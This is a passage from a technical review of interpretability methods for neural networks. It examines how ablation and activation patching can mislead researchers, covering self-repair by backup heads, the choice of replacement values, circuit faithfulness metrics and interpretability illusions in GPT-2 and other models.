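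Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the earliest one does it and leaves a signal that keeps the others from repeating it. In support, they found that GPT-2 small's backup heads began to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Anecdotal evidence suggests, however, that induction heads don't have backups of this kind.

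They don't conclude that researchers should give up ablation. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head that loses half its measured effect to self-repair will still stand out. Ablation is less reliable for components of borderline importance and for narrow tasks where self-repair is almost complete.

### Removing the backup as well

A researcher who suspects a backup can remove it along with the original component. Testing every pair of heads takes too many runs, so Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, start from a set of heads $\mathcal{S}$ that they already believe to be important. They measure how much ablating another head $u$ changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with $\mathcal{S}$ removed:

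$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ without } \mathcal{S} \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ with } \mathcal{S} \text{ present}.$$

A head that matters equally in both conditions scores zero, and a backup scores high. This takes about two evaluations per candidate.

In GPT-2 small, removing three name movers lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

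Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers but held the backups' outputs at their normal values, so that the backups couldn't respond. This lowered the logit difference by 0.57. This result is better evidence of repair than the rise in direct effect, because it shows that the model's performance depended on the change in the backups' output.

Their score ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to about 40%. The score therefore depended on which heads they removed, not just on how much damage this did to the model.

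The evidence beyond this one circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the rank correlation between the score and directly measured repair averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the method selected induction heads to add to an incomplete circuit. Adding these heads worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, and better than adding the model's next-ranked induction heads in five.

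### Counterweights

Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant", which suggests that they become active when the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair comes from an opposition already operating in the intact model.

Their argument starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. Suppose a neuron that the model relies on for its verdict has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to any value $v$ while the model reads the true statement amounts to giving a certain dose of the difference between the two:

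$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the midpoint, 3, and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first, −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 is a dose of 1, the midpoint is a dose of 0, and swapping in the false statement's value is a dose of −1. Zeroing the neuron is a dose of −1.5, which overshoots the swap. An ordinary ablation therefore gives a single dose that the experimenter didn't choose and that differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

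They next measured how much a later neuron or head contributed to the right verdict at several doses. If it were a backup that switches on after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. They found approximately a straight line:

$$\text{contribution}(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

They call a component with a negative slope $\gamma$ a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line gives a contribution of −0.94 in the intact model, −0.22 at the midpoint and 0.51 after a full swap. Anyone comparing only the first and last values would think the neuron had started compensating for the swap, although it responded to the verdict signal by the same rule throughout.

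The main experiments used true-or-false questions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Among 81 later components that those neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. The lines also explained 65% to 91% of the variance in contributions at two doses left out of the fit.

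Those two doses lay between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted them better than the straight line did, and a slightly curved fit did better still. The results are stronger evidence against a sudden switch in these components than for an exactly linear law.

On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten later heads tested followed the law, all of them as counterweights. The head already known as a copy suppressor had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. The five known backups that qualified had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13, and two more had slopes indistinguishable from zero. The account therefore fits the suppressor's behaviour very well, but it is less clear how much of the backups' behaviour it explains. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out components that do nothing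 until an ablation activates them.

The dispute is partly about words. A model's weights don't change during an ablation, so its capacity to compensate must have been there beforehand. But how B in the earlier example responds to changes in A affects how we should read the result. If B responds in proportion, then A normally adds 3 and keeps B's output 2 lower than it would otherwise be, so A's net contribution is 1, as the ablation shows. If B switches on only after a severe loss of A's output, it doesn't offset smaller changes, and 1 understates how much the answer normally depends on A.

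### A disagreement that needs no repair

A component can also look essential under patching and dispensable under ablation even when no other component responds to the ablation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which several components add to a score whose sign decides the answer.

Take two components and two inputs. On the first input each component contributes 1, so the score is 2. On the second, each contributes −0.5, so the score is −1 and the model gives the opposite answer. Now intervene on the second input:

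- Patching either component from the first input replaces −0.5 with 1. The score becomes 0.5 and the answer flips.
- Ablating either component replaces −0.5 with 0. The score becomes −0.5 and the answer stays the same.

Patching changes the score by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, here 1.5. Ablation changes it by the size of the component's contribution on one of them, here 0.5. In general, neither quantity limits the other. No self-repair occurs here, though a researcher who saw patching change the answer and ablation leave it unchanged might suspect it. Recording the score as well as the answer would at least show that ablation had an effect.

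The "collapse" in the paper's title happens when an ablation removes everything that distinguishes the two inputs. The model must then give both the same score, so it gets one right and the other wrong. If the ablation leaves the average of the two scores unchanged, the input it still gets right is the one that originally had the larger margin.

Khemais tested these ideas on small Transformers that had to look up the value of a key, which the prompt gave either directly or in code. In one network, patching a single MLP flipped the answer on 85% of pairs, while ablating the same MLP left 43% of answers wrong. The theory allows a larger contrast between the two effects.

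*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026), a companion paper, compares patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five prompts of the John-and-Mary type. On a scale where 1 is the full difference that patching should restore, the effects of patching and ablating the same six components differed by 0.22 to 0.85. Later components could respond in this model, so the gap may include both self-repair and the difference that the theory predicts.

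### What a null ablation licenses

When an ablation changes nothing, researchers can conclude that the model does as well without that component on the prompts they tested, by the measure they chose and with the replacement they used. This is enough to justify deleting the component for that purpose. It doesn't show that the component normally does nothing, or that two components with null results can be deleted together.

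An ablation can understate a component's role, but it can also exaggerate it if it disrupts later components. The ablation effect is therefore not a reliable lower bound on the component's role, although the online notes *Causal Interventions* treat it as one.

Further ablations can distinguish between some of the possibilities. For heads A and B, the table shows the drop in logits that each intervention would cause under three explanations of why ablating A causes a drop of 1.

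| Explanation | Halve A's output | Remove A | Remove A, hold B at its normal output | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes 3, and B responds in proportion | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A writes 3, and B switches on once A has lost more than half its output | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| A writes 1, and B doesn't respond | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Paired ablation shows that B is compensating, because removing both heads has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. It can't show whether B responds gradually or all at once, since the first two rows match in the last three columns. Graded ablation can show this, but by itself it can't distinguish a proportional response from no response, so a researcher needs both methods to determine A's role.

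Paired ablation requires researchers to choose a second component that they suspect is compensating for the first, and a null result for one pair doesn't rule out compensation by a third component. Graded ablation is informative only within the range of values that a component normally takes. Ahmad and colleagues found that their straight lines no longer fit beyond the full swap.

Removing more components doesn't always strengthen an effect. In one of the small networks that Khemais trained, ablating a single head made the network decode 93% of keys that were not in code. Ablating both that head and the MLP in the same layer caused the opposite mistake, making the network read 98% of coded keys literally. A large joint effect could therefore come from a new disruption rather than the loss of a backup, so paired ablations need controls, such as the equally damaging sets of heads that Gong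 and colleagues removed.

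## How much does the result depend on how the ablation is done?

Two researchers can remove the same head from the same model and reach opposite conclusions about it, even if no later component compensates for the loss. They have to choose what to replace the head's output with, where in the attention block and at which tokens to intervene, and how to score the model afterwards. If the replacement is an average, they also have to choose the text to average over. Any of these choices can change the result.

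### Zero, an average, or another input's value

Suppose a head writes a single number to the residual stream, 2.1 when a text belongs to class A and 1.9 when it belongs to class B. Its average output is 2. Setting the output to 2 removes only the 0.2 difference between the classes. Setting it to 0 also removes the constant 2, which later layers received throughout training and may depend on.

The damage depends on how later layers use the head. One hypothetical model uses it as a switch. Other components work out the class, and a later neuron passes on their answer only if the head's output is above 1. A second model reads the class from the head's output by computing 10 × (output − 2), where a positive score means A. The table shows what both models do with a text of class A.

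| Replacement | Head's output | Head used as a switch | Class read from the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | Answers A | Score of 1, answers A |
| Zero | 0 | Gives no answer | Score of −20, answers B |
| Mean | 2 | Answers A | Score of 0, no preference |
| Value from a class B text | 1.9 | Answers A | Score of −1, answers B |

Zeroing breaks both models, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Mean ablation and resampling harm only the model that gets the class from this head. Zeroing also produces a score of −20, far outside the range that real texts would produce in the second model.

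The result can depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small open model Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Zeroing 12 selected MLP neurons reduced the right option's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions barely changed the lead. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. The model depends on these neurons' output, but that output doesn't seem to carry information about the particular question. Yavuz had selected the neurons for their effect when zeroed, which favours neurons with a large constant output.

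The gap can be larger still in vision Transformers. Some of these have register tokens, which correspond to no part of the image and can store global information. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) zeroed the registers in a small version of the model DINOv3, and its accuracy at classifying images fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. When they instead replaced the registers with their averages, random noise of the same mean and variance, or registers from other images, accuracy stayed between 62.0% and 62.1%. To check that replacing a token with its average could lower accuracy, they did the same to the CLS token, which is used to classify the image, and accuracy fell to 0.1%, which is chance. The model's accuracy therefore depends on having register-like values, but apparently not on those values coming from the image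 being classified.

In other models, the choice between zero and mean ablation hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K maths problems by 40.6%, and mean ablation cut it by 36.3%. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated sets of heads and MLPs in five models on six tasks, and the accuracy losses from the two methods correlated at 0.97.

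The methods may agree when average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.988 between them in five models whose averages were close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often weren't. However, that study replaced activations with a single average over all the units in a model. A unit always at 2 and another always at −2 would average zero, so the high correlations don't show that using each unit's own average would have given the same result.

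Zeroing is the right test for someone who plans to delete a head, because a deleted head writes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, defends zeroing on these grounds, as a way to test what happens when a group of heads is completely off. It also gives a weaker reason, which is that mean ablation didn't distinguish between two groups of heads, lowering performance from about 60 to about 50 for both. The results might be similar because the groups differ little in the information they carry, and a researcher who changes the replacement until a difference appears is more likely to find a spurious one.

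### Which text the average comes from

In May 2026 a hobbyist described on a forum how the choice of replacement value had nearly led to a false discovery. One feature in an SAE for layer 12 of the open model Gemma-2-2B seemed to respond to repeated words and phrases. Zeroing head 3 of that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the hobbyist began writing up a circuit in which this head drove the feature. But when the head's output was replaced with its average, the activation rose by 7%. Under mean ablation, none of the heads listed in the post changed the activation by more than about 14%.

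Head 3 may still be involved. The average came from the 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals that something has been repeated, its average over those sequences may preserve part of the signal and keep the feature active. Using an average over text without repetitions would be a better test. The result also covers only one feature in one layer, but it shows that a clear effect under zeroing can disappear when an average is used instead.

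"Mean ablation" is an incomplete description until researchers say which text they averaged over. On the John-and-Mary task, an average over similar sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next. An average over ordinary web pages removes much of that information too, so it tests more of what the model does on the task.

### The best constant

An average can also be a value that a component never produces. Suppose a head writes 2 on 90% of inputs and 12 on the rest, and a later component raises an alarm whenever the value differs from 2 by more than 0.5. The average is 3, so mean ablation raises the alarm on every input and makes the model wrong 90% of the time, as does zeroing. Drawing the value from a random input makes the model wrong 18% of the time, and fixing it at 2 makes the model wrong 10% of the time.

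Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least harm. They argue that the importance of a component should be the gap between the model's normal performance and the best it could manage without any information from that component about the current input. An ordinary replacement can cause two kinds of harm. Deletion removes information that the model needed. Spoofing adds misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that it never met in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson choose

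$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,L\big(M(x;a),\,M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. They find $a^*$ by starting from the average and improving it step by step with gradient descent.

The constant that does the least harm is at least as good as any other replacement that ignores the current input. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can do better. A value from a random input is a random choice among constants, so its average harm can't be lower than the harm from the best constant.

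On GPT-2 small's name task, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. If Li and Janson interpret the excess harm correctly, the usual methods measure mostly spoofing for a typical component. The choice of method also changes how components rank. Li and Janson compared each method with a more careful one that takes activations from the same sentence with different names, which is possible only for tasks where researchers can write such pairs. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this method, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zeroing.

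The ablation method also affects where researchers think a model recalls facts. An established method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "Eiffel Tower", then restores the activations of a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. In GPT-2-XL, restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%. Li and Janson replaced the subject with an optimal constant instead of adding noise, and the evidence then pointed to fewer layers. Restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average recovery for windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%.

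Whether all of the excess counts as "spoofing" depends on what importance means. In the switch example, any constant above 1 preserves the answer, so optimal ablation assigns the head no importance. That is correct if importance means carrying information about the input, but the model would still fail if an engineer deleted the head. Li and Janson also fitted many constants at once to test how well a small part of GPT-2 small performs when everything else is ablated. It performed much better than with other replacements, but the fitted constants themselves may account for some of the improvement, for example by making all names more likely.

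### Published circuits under other settings

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe performs a task. Its faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains when they ablate everything else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies, found that no two used the same method, and retested three of the circuits.

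The best known is the circuit for the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found it reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. They had replaced whole heads with averages, at particular tokens. Miller and colleagues varied these settings and got scores from below 0% to above 100%:

- Ablating connections between components instead of whole heads raised the average to nearly 150%, so the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.
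- Resampling gave lower scores than averages, clearly so for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token instead of the specified ones lowered the scores.
- Taking the average over more sentences raised the scores.

The result also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores for single prompts also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the full model barely prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while matching it on few individual prompts.

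The second circuit completes the documentation of Python functions in a four-layer, attention-only model. In the original test it chose the right word on 58% of prompts, about as often as the full model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of heads, the circuit scored much better with averages as replacements than with resampled values. It scored low when restricted to the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that other positions contribute substantially.

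The third, in Pythia-2.8B, picks which of three sports a famous athlete plays. With resampling, its accuracy was 0%. This is below the 33% expected from guessing because the resampled activations always came from a player of a different sport, which pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The original researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, so the 0% accuracy doesn't refute their claim.

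Even when a model's algorithm is known, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method, so it can't settle which method is best. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny Transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training. At each position, the model reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zeroing, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Whether the connection belongs in the correct circuit therefore depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zeroing and then marked down three automatic search methods that relied on resampling. When Miller and colleagues used resampling for both the definition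 and the search, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

Tests that keep a few components and replace the rest seem especially sensitive to the choice of replacement. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, identified the components that contributed most to individual predictions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. Replacing those components changed the prediction in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with averages and 75% with resampled values. Keeping them and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with averages and 3% with resampled values. Zeros score highest in the second test partly because many of the replaced components normally work against the predicted token, and zeroing them removes that effect.

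More recent studies have begun to include such checks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) computes its averages on one set of examples, tests circuits on another, and repeats an experiment using zeros instead because of Miller and colleagues' results. Gong and colleagues recalculated their score for finding backup heads with four kinds of replacement, and it identified the known backups about equally well with each. However, according to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that are good at finding important components under activation patching do much worse under zero ablation.

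### Cutting in the wrong place

Some variation comes from mistakes in the code. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating single heads in GPT-2 small and found that it didn't remove any heads.

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head produces a vector $z_h$ of 64 numbers. The attention block joins these vectors into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the output projection, before adding the result to the stream:

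$$\text{output} = W\,[z_1;\,z_2;\,\dots;\,z_{12}].$$

To remove head $h$, the program should have set $z_h$ to zero before the projection. Instead, it set a block of 64 numbers to zero after the projection, when each number could already contain contributions from all 12 heads. For example, suppose two heads produce 1 and 2, and the projection outputs their sum and their difference. The normal output is (3, −1). Removing the first head gives (2, −2), and removing the second gives (1, 1). Zeroing the first number after the projection gives (0, −1), which doesn't match the result of removing either head.

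Huang ran both versions on a task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects in the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. The result was the same in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. The faulty version runs without errors and produces a ranking, so nothing in its output would alert a researcher to the problem.

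### Floors and ceilings

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of these copying problems right. It got none right on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there and every head would look irrelevant. Its accuracy on the copying task was close to the maximum, where an ablation can reduce the model's confidence without lowering accuracy, as in the John-and-Mary example.

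Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which has room to fall in both cases. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by an average of 0.412, which brings the probability down to about 29%.

### Matched controls

The heads at the top of a ranking are partly there by luck, so their effects tend to look smaller on new data. To allow for this, Huang chose the five heads using one half of the 200 copying examples and measured their effects on the other half, which is where the figure of 0.412 comes from. The ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974.

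Huang then tested whether other heads would have had as large an effect. In 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average effect of removing a head was 0.029, and 90% of the sets fell between −0.033 and 0.113. Another 1,000 sets, which matched the layers of the chosen heads but excluded the heads themselves, averaged 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412, so the effect is real and doesn't just come from choosing influential layers.

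The evidence that the heads matter specifically for copying is weaker. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27. The effect on copying was larger by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least that large. Huang had decided beforehand to repeat the test with 500 examples per task and report the outcome regardless. The difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. The chosen heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test.

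Huang therefore claims that the effect replicates, but not that the heads have a role specific to copying. Even the failed test is hard to interpret, because GPT-2 small can't do the sums even without ablation. A task it can do would make a better comparison. Four of the five heads are also in the first two layers, where zeroing disturbs the input to almost everything else. Huang used only zero ablation and suggests repeating the test with averages or resampled values instead of zeros. Until that is done, the heads might, like Yavuz's neurons, supply a constant that the model needs for any task.

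Li and Subramani's results suggest that this lack of specificity is common. For most of their tasks, removing a circuit made of heads and MLPs did more damage than removing a random set with the same numbers of each, but removing the circuit for a different task did almost as much. The average difference in damage between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found by one search method and 5.4 for those found by another. Circuits made of individual neurons were far more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. A random control rules out the possibility that removing any set of that size would do as much damage, but showing that a component is specific to one task requires a comparison across tasks.

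### Whether ablation is only another proxy

A defender of proxy metrics could argue that if an ablation score depends on the replacement, the text, the tokens and the metric, it seems to be another proxy for importance, and one that takes a lot of compute. Hinostroza and colleagues also used accuracy losses from one particular kind of ablation, the removal of whole layers, to discredit the cosine-similarity score.

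The objection is right that no ablation measures importance in general. Each setting tests something narrower, such as whether the model can do without the constant part of a head's output or without the part that varies between inputs. But every setting still tests what the model's output depends on, which the angle between a layer's input and output doesn't measure. Differences between the settings' results are also informative. If zeroing hurts performance but resampling doesn't, as with the capital-city neurons, the model probably relies on a constant activation, and researchers can check this by measuring how much the activations vary. No comparable adjustment to a cosine would show that a later layer amplifies a small change.

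The same freedom makes it easier to mislead, because a researcher with four replacements, two metrics and several datasets has many chances to find a striking effect and report only that one. Fixing the settings in advance prevents this, as does reporting every combination, but stating the settings used does not. The purpose of the experiment often determines the main setting. An engineer who intends to delete a head should zero its output. Someone who thinks a head signals which name occurred twice should replace its output with the one it produces on a sentence where the other name occurs twice.

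## Does a successful intervention reveal the model's normal mechanism?

A patch can change a model's answer exactly as a researcher predicted and still show little about how the model normally reaches its answers, because the patch may open a pathway that is normally inactive. According to Lin and Liu, one assumption behind activation patching is that the patch does not open such a pathway, but there is good evidence that some patches do.

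### A patch through an unused route

A component may store several facts at once, so researchers often patch a single direction in its activation instead of the whole activation. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the component's activations on inputs A and B, then patching B with A's value gives

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from B.

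Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a successful intervention can mislead, using a network with three hidden numbers. An input $x$ produces the state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number doesn't affect the output and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output. Input A is 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. Input B is −1, which gives the state (−1, 0, −1) and the output −1.

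If we patch B with A's value along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length 1, the formula adds (1, 1, 0) to B's state, which becomes (0, 1, −1). The output is then 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the answer for A. But the output does not depend on the first number, and without the patch the second number is zero on every input.

The patch works because the direction combines two numbers. The first differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, while the second affects the output but is the same for both inputs. Patching along the direction uses the difference in the first number to change the second, which flips the output. Patching either number alone doesn't flip it, and replacing both with their values from A gives (1, 0, −1), which leaves the output at −1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch succeeds through a dormant pathway that the network doesn't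 use on its own.

MLP layers have plenty of room for such pathways. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a dormant pathway in the John-and-Mary task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and name movers in later layers use it to attend to the other name. Earlier ablations had suggested that the layer 8 MLP plays almost no part in the task. The researchers searched it anyway with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the answers as a proposed algorithm predicts. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much this reduced the right name's logit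 lead over the wrong one.

| What the patch replaced in the MLP | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that can't | 0% | 0% |
| All the neurons | −8% | 0% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly increased the right name's lead, even though it replaced everything the successful patch had replaced and more. The test sentences used names, objects and templates that didn't appear in training, so DAS hadn't just memorised examples. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. A random layer contains no learned mechanism, so the patch's success can't be evidence of one.

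The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also show that such patches are closely related to a popular method of editing facts by slightly changing one MLP's weights. Earlier research found that these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A dormant pathway would explain why, and it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

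### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept that these effects occur but regard them as facts about how networks represent information. Natural activations vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, so even a direction the model uses may have a component in those ignored directions.

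To show this, Wu and colleagues apply the test from the second row of the table to the three-number network. Everyone agrees that the third number carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would wrongly reject (0, 0, 1).

Wu and colleagues leave (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its shortened length. Patching along a direction normally means scaling it to length 1 first. This turns B's state into (−1, 0.8, −0.6), whose output is 1, so the patch keeps its whole effect. (Wu and colleagues mention the scaling but expect it to make the loss of effect larger.) However, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes the test too, because this network's output depends on only one direction and the part that affects the output is the same for both. Wu and colleagues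 are therefore right that the test can't always separate good directions from bad ones, even though their figure is wrong. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output depends on hundreds of directions.

They also doubt that the MLP result needed explaining. They think that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing, and their own experiments on another model flipped about 85%. The right name's lead can shrink by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, if its probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, its lead would halve, but the model would still favor it. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with effects of this size could together flip the answer. Even so, this MLP would not have misled a researcher who required a high rate of flipped answers.

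That safeguard wouldn't have helped in the experiments on facts, where the patches often did flip the answer. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Success then supports only the trivial algorithm "give the other prompt's answer". They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

One could also say that the unused route isn't dormant. In the three-number network, the direction (1, 1, 0) can be seen as contributing $x$ to the output and the direction (1, −1, 0) as contributing $-x$. These contributions normally cancel, but the patch changes one without the other. We can't tell from the network's behaviour which description is right. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the small network but find it implausible for GPT-2, because their argument implies that almost any MLP between two communicating components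 would contain such a cancelling pair. The experiment with random weights supports them. Under either description, the MLP as a whole contributes nothing useful to the position signal, and patching the whole component was enough to show this.

### States the model never produces

No input to the three-number network produces the patched state (0, 1, −1), because the second number is zero for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this problem is general. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that patching coordinates between enough pairs of states will eventually produce a state outside the natural ones, unless the natural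 states fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

They also tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and DAS. In every case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural activations differed from each other.

An intervention that produces an unusual state is often harmless. If later layers ignore the direction in which the state is unusual, or respond only to whether a number is positive, the output is the same as for a natural state. To show when it matters, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if any unit is active and to class B otherwise. They took two inputs from each class and patched the B inputs by adding the average difference between the classes.

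| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed, but the first works by activating unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the answers would think the patch had recreated the network's normal mechanism for classifying an input as A. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, so testing it on a few prompts wouldn't reveal everything it does.

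Grant and colleagues constructed these harmful cases by hand. They acknowledge that their measurements on language models show that unnatural states are common, but not that these states led anyone to a false conclusion. The MLP in GPT-2 small is a real example. Before the patch, its output along the direction that the name movers read varied only weakly with the order of the names. After the patch, it varied strongly and with the opposite sign.

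As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states with the values it is supposed to represent. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial task with ten classes, the penalty reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions DAS found worked better on classes left out of training. Keeping patched states closer to natural ones makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

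Interventions on SAE features have a further complication. If researchers edit a feature and then replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, they also delete everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change that the edit makes:

$$h' = h + D(z' - z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature values before and after the edit and $D$ is the matrix that turns features back into an activation. This separates the effect of the edit from reconstruction error, although $h'$ may still be a state that the model would never produce. They suggest using feature values that occur on real inputs, and comparing the result with edits of the same size to other features.

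### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Copying a component's whole activation from another input gives that component a natural value, but leaves it in a model that is otherwise processing a different text. Its effect then depends on which text that is. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how much this matters. Let $Y(r, m)$ be the model's logit difference when the component has its activation from input $m$ and the model otherwise runs on input $r$. With a clean prompt $c$ and a corrupted prompt $k$,

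$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(k,c) - Y(k,k), \qquad \text{noising effect} = Y(c,c) - Y(c,k),$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising effect} - \text{denoising effect}.$$

If the component's contribution simply added to everyone else's, the two effects would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

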